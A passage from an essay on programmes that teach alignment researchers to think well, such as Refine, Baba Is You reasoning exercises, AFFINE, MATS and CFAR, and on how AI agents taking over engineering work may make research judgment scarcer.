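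A three-month programme with five participants is too small a test to show that nobody can teach originality. One observer thought Shimi's measure was too harsh, since even an excellent programme would mostly produce variations on existing approaches. The benefits may also have come later. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, went on to help organise ILIAD, the conference Wentworth held up as an example. But Conjecture did not run Refine again, partly because Shimi thought MATS was doing a good job of training theorists and was open to some of his ideas.

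Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, has tried a narrower approach, using exercises that quickly show people whether their thinking was right. One uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules are sentences that players can take apart. Breaking up "wall is stop", for example, lets the player walk through walls. Participants have to solve a level on the first attempt, so they must plan the whole solution before moving.

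According to Wentworth, Arnold's workshop apparently reproduced one of Carol's excuses very reliably. A player who can't see how to reach a certain word may assume that there is another way to move it, and insist that the level would be impossible otherwise. The player can then find out by playing whether the assumption was true, which is the kind of practical test that Salamon thought CFAR lacked. However, Wentworth gave no figures, and an exercise that exposes a bad habit does not necessarily cure it. Players also know that the puzzle has a solution, while someone working on alignment can't be sure that their problem has one.

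Another teacher of thinking skills doubted that the moment Wentworth described was always a flinch. This teacher asks students to think aloud and sometimes deliberately gives them problems they don't know how to start. The students usually fall silent, and that seems to be when they start thinking properly. If so, a good exercise should prolong that silence, and a programme full of talks and deadlines may interrupt it.

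A newer retreat tries to do this over a longer period. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes an intensive seminar where participants teach one another and look for new ways to frame the deepest difficulties of alignment. An evening planned for reading papers might turn into a debate at a whiteboard. The seminar combines Refine's aim with the residential setting of a CFAR workshop. The organisers published their account a month after it ended, which is too soon to know whether the new framings will lead to research.

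MATS has had more success raising such questions through fellows' research plans than in separate strategy discussions. After the 2025 interviews, it recommended giving researchers a broader view of the field, including forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different research agendas. It also suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste and independence. That could make fellows take both more seriously, but mentors are poorly placed to judge how independent fellows are of them.

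### What changes as AI does more of the engineering

These attempts matter more if AI can do the rest of a junior researcher's job, and employers told MATS in late 2025 that it had begun to. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole program features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors because they noticed badly designed code and told the AI how to correct it. Juniors often accepted whatever the AI produced, and someone had to rewrite it later. The interviewer added that AI companies still wanted people who run experiments quickly, but increasingly only those with exceptional research taste.

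The interviews suggest that the ability to judge work is becoming scarcer than the ability to produce it. They are weaker evidence about choosing research questions, because someone who can spot badly designed code may not know which problems are worth studying. The interviews are also a year old, and newer AI tools may need less correcting, so judgment may not remain the scarcer skill over a whole career.

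This is a weak argument for reviving the reasoning workshops. The senior engineers could presumably spot bad code because they had written and repaired a lot of code, so their judgment depended on detailed knowledge of the subject. A workshop might teach people to ask what would prove a result wrong, a useful habit for anyone checking an AI system's work. But CFAR's own survey found no clear improvement in reasoning, and one commenter who had been close to the project admitted that it often fell short of the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific field.

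Mentorship fits the need better, because a mentor can watch someone choose a problem, explain why the choice was poor and let them try again. This requires letting the fellow choose. Twelve weeks used to leave time for about one project, so it made sense for the mentor to pick it. If agents can do much of the engineering in days, a fellow could propose several questions, test each one quickly and defend the best to someone other than the mentor. That would give fellows far more practice at choosing problems, the skill employers find hardest to teach, although no programme has yet shown that it works.

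Making experiments easier to run could also worsen Wentworth's problem. One of his readers expected AI models to be much better at conventional safety research than at the central problems, because there is more of it to learn from, and wanted to build software to counteract this. Without such an effort, a fellow with ten agents may do ten times as much of the research that is easiest to do. The fellow may also begin to defer to the agents, as the junior engineers did when they accepted badly designed code.
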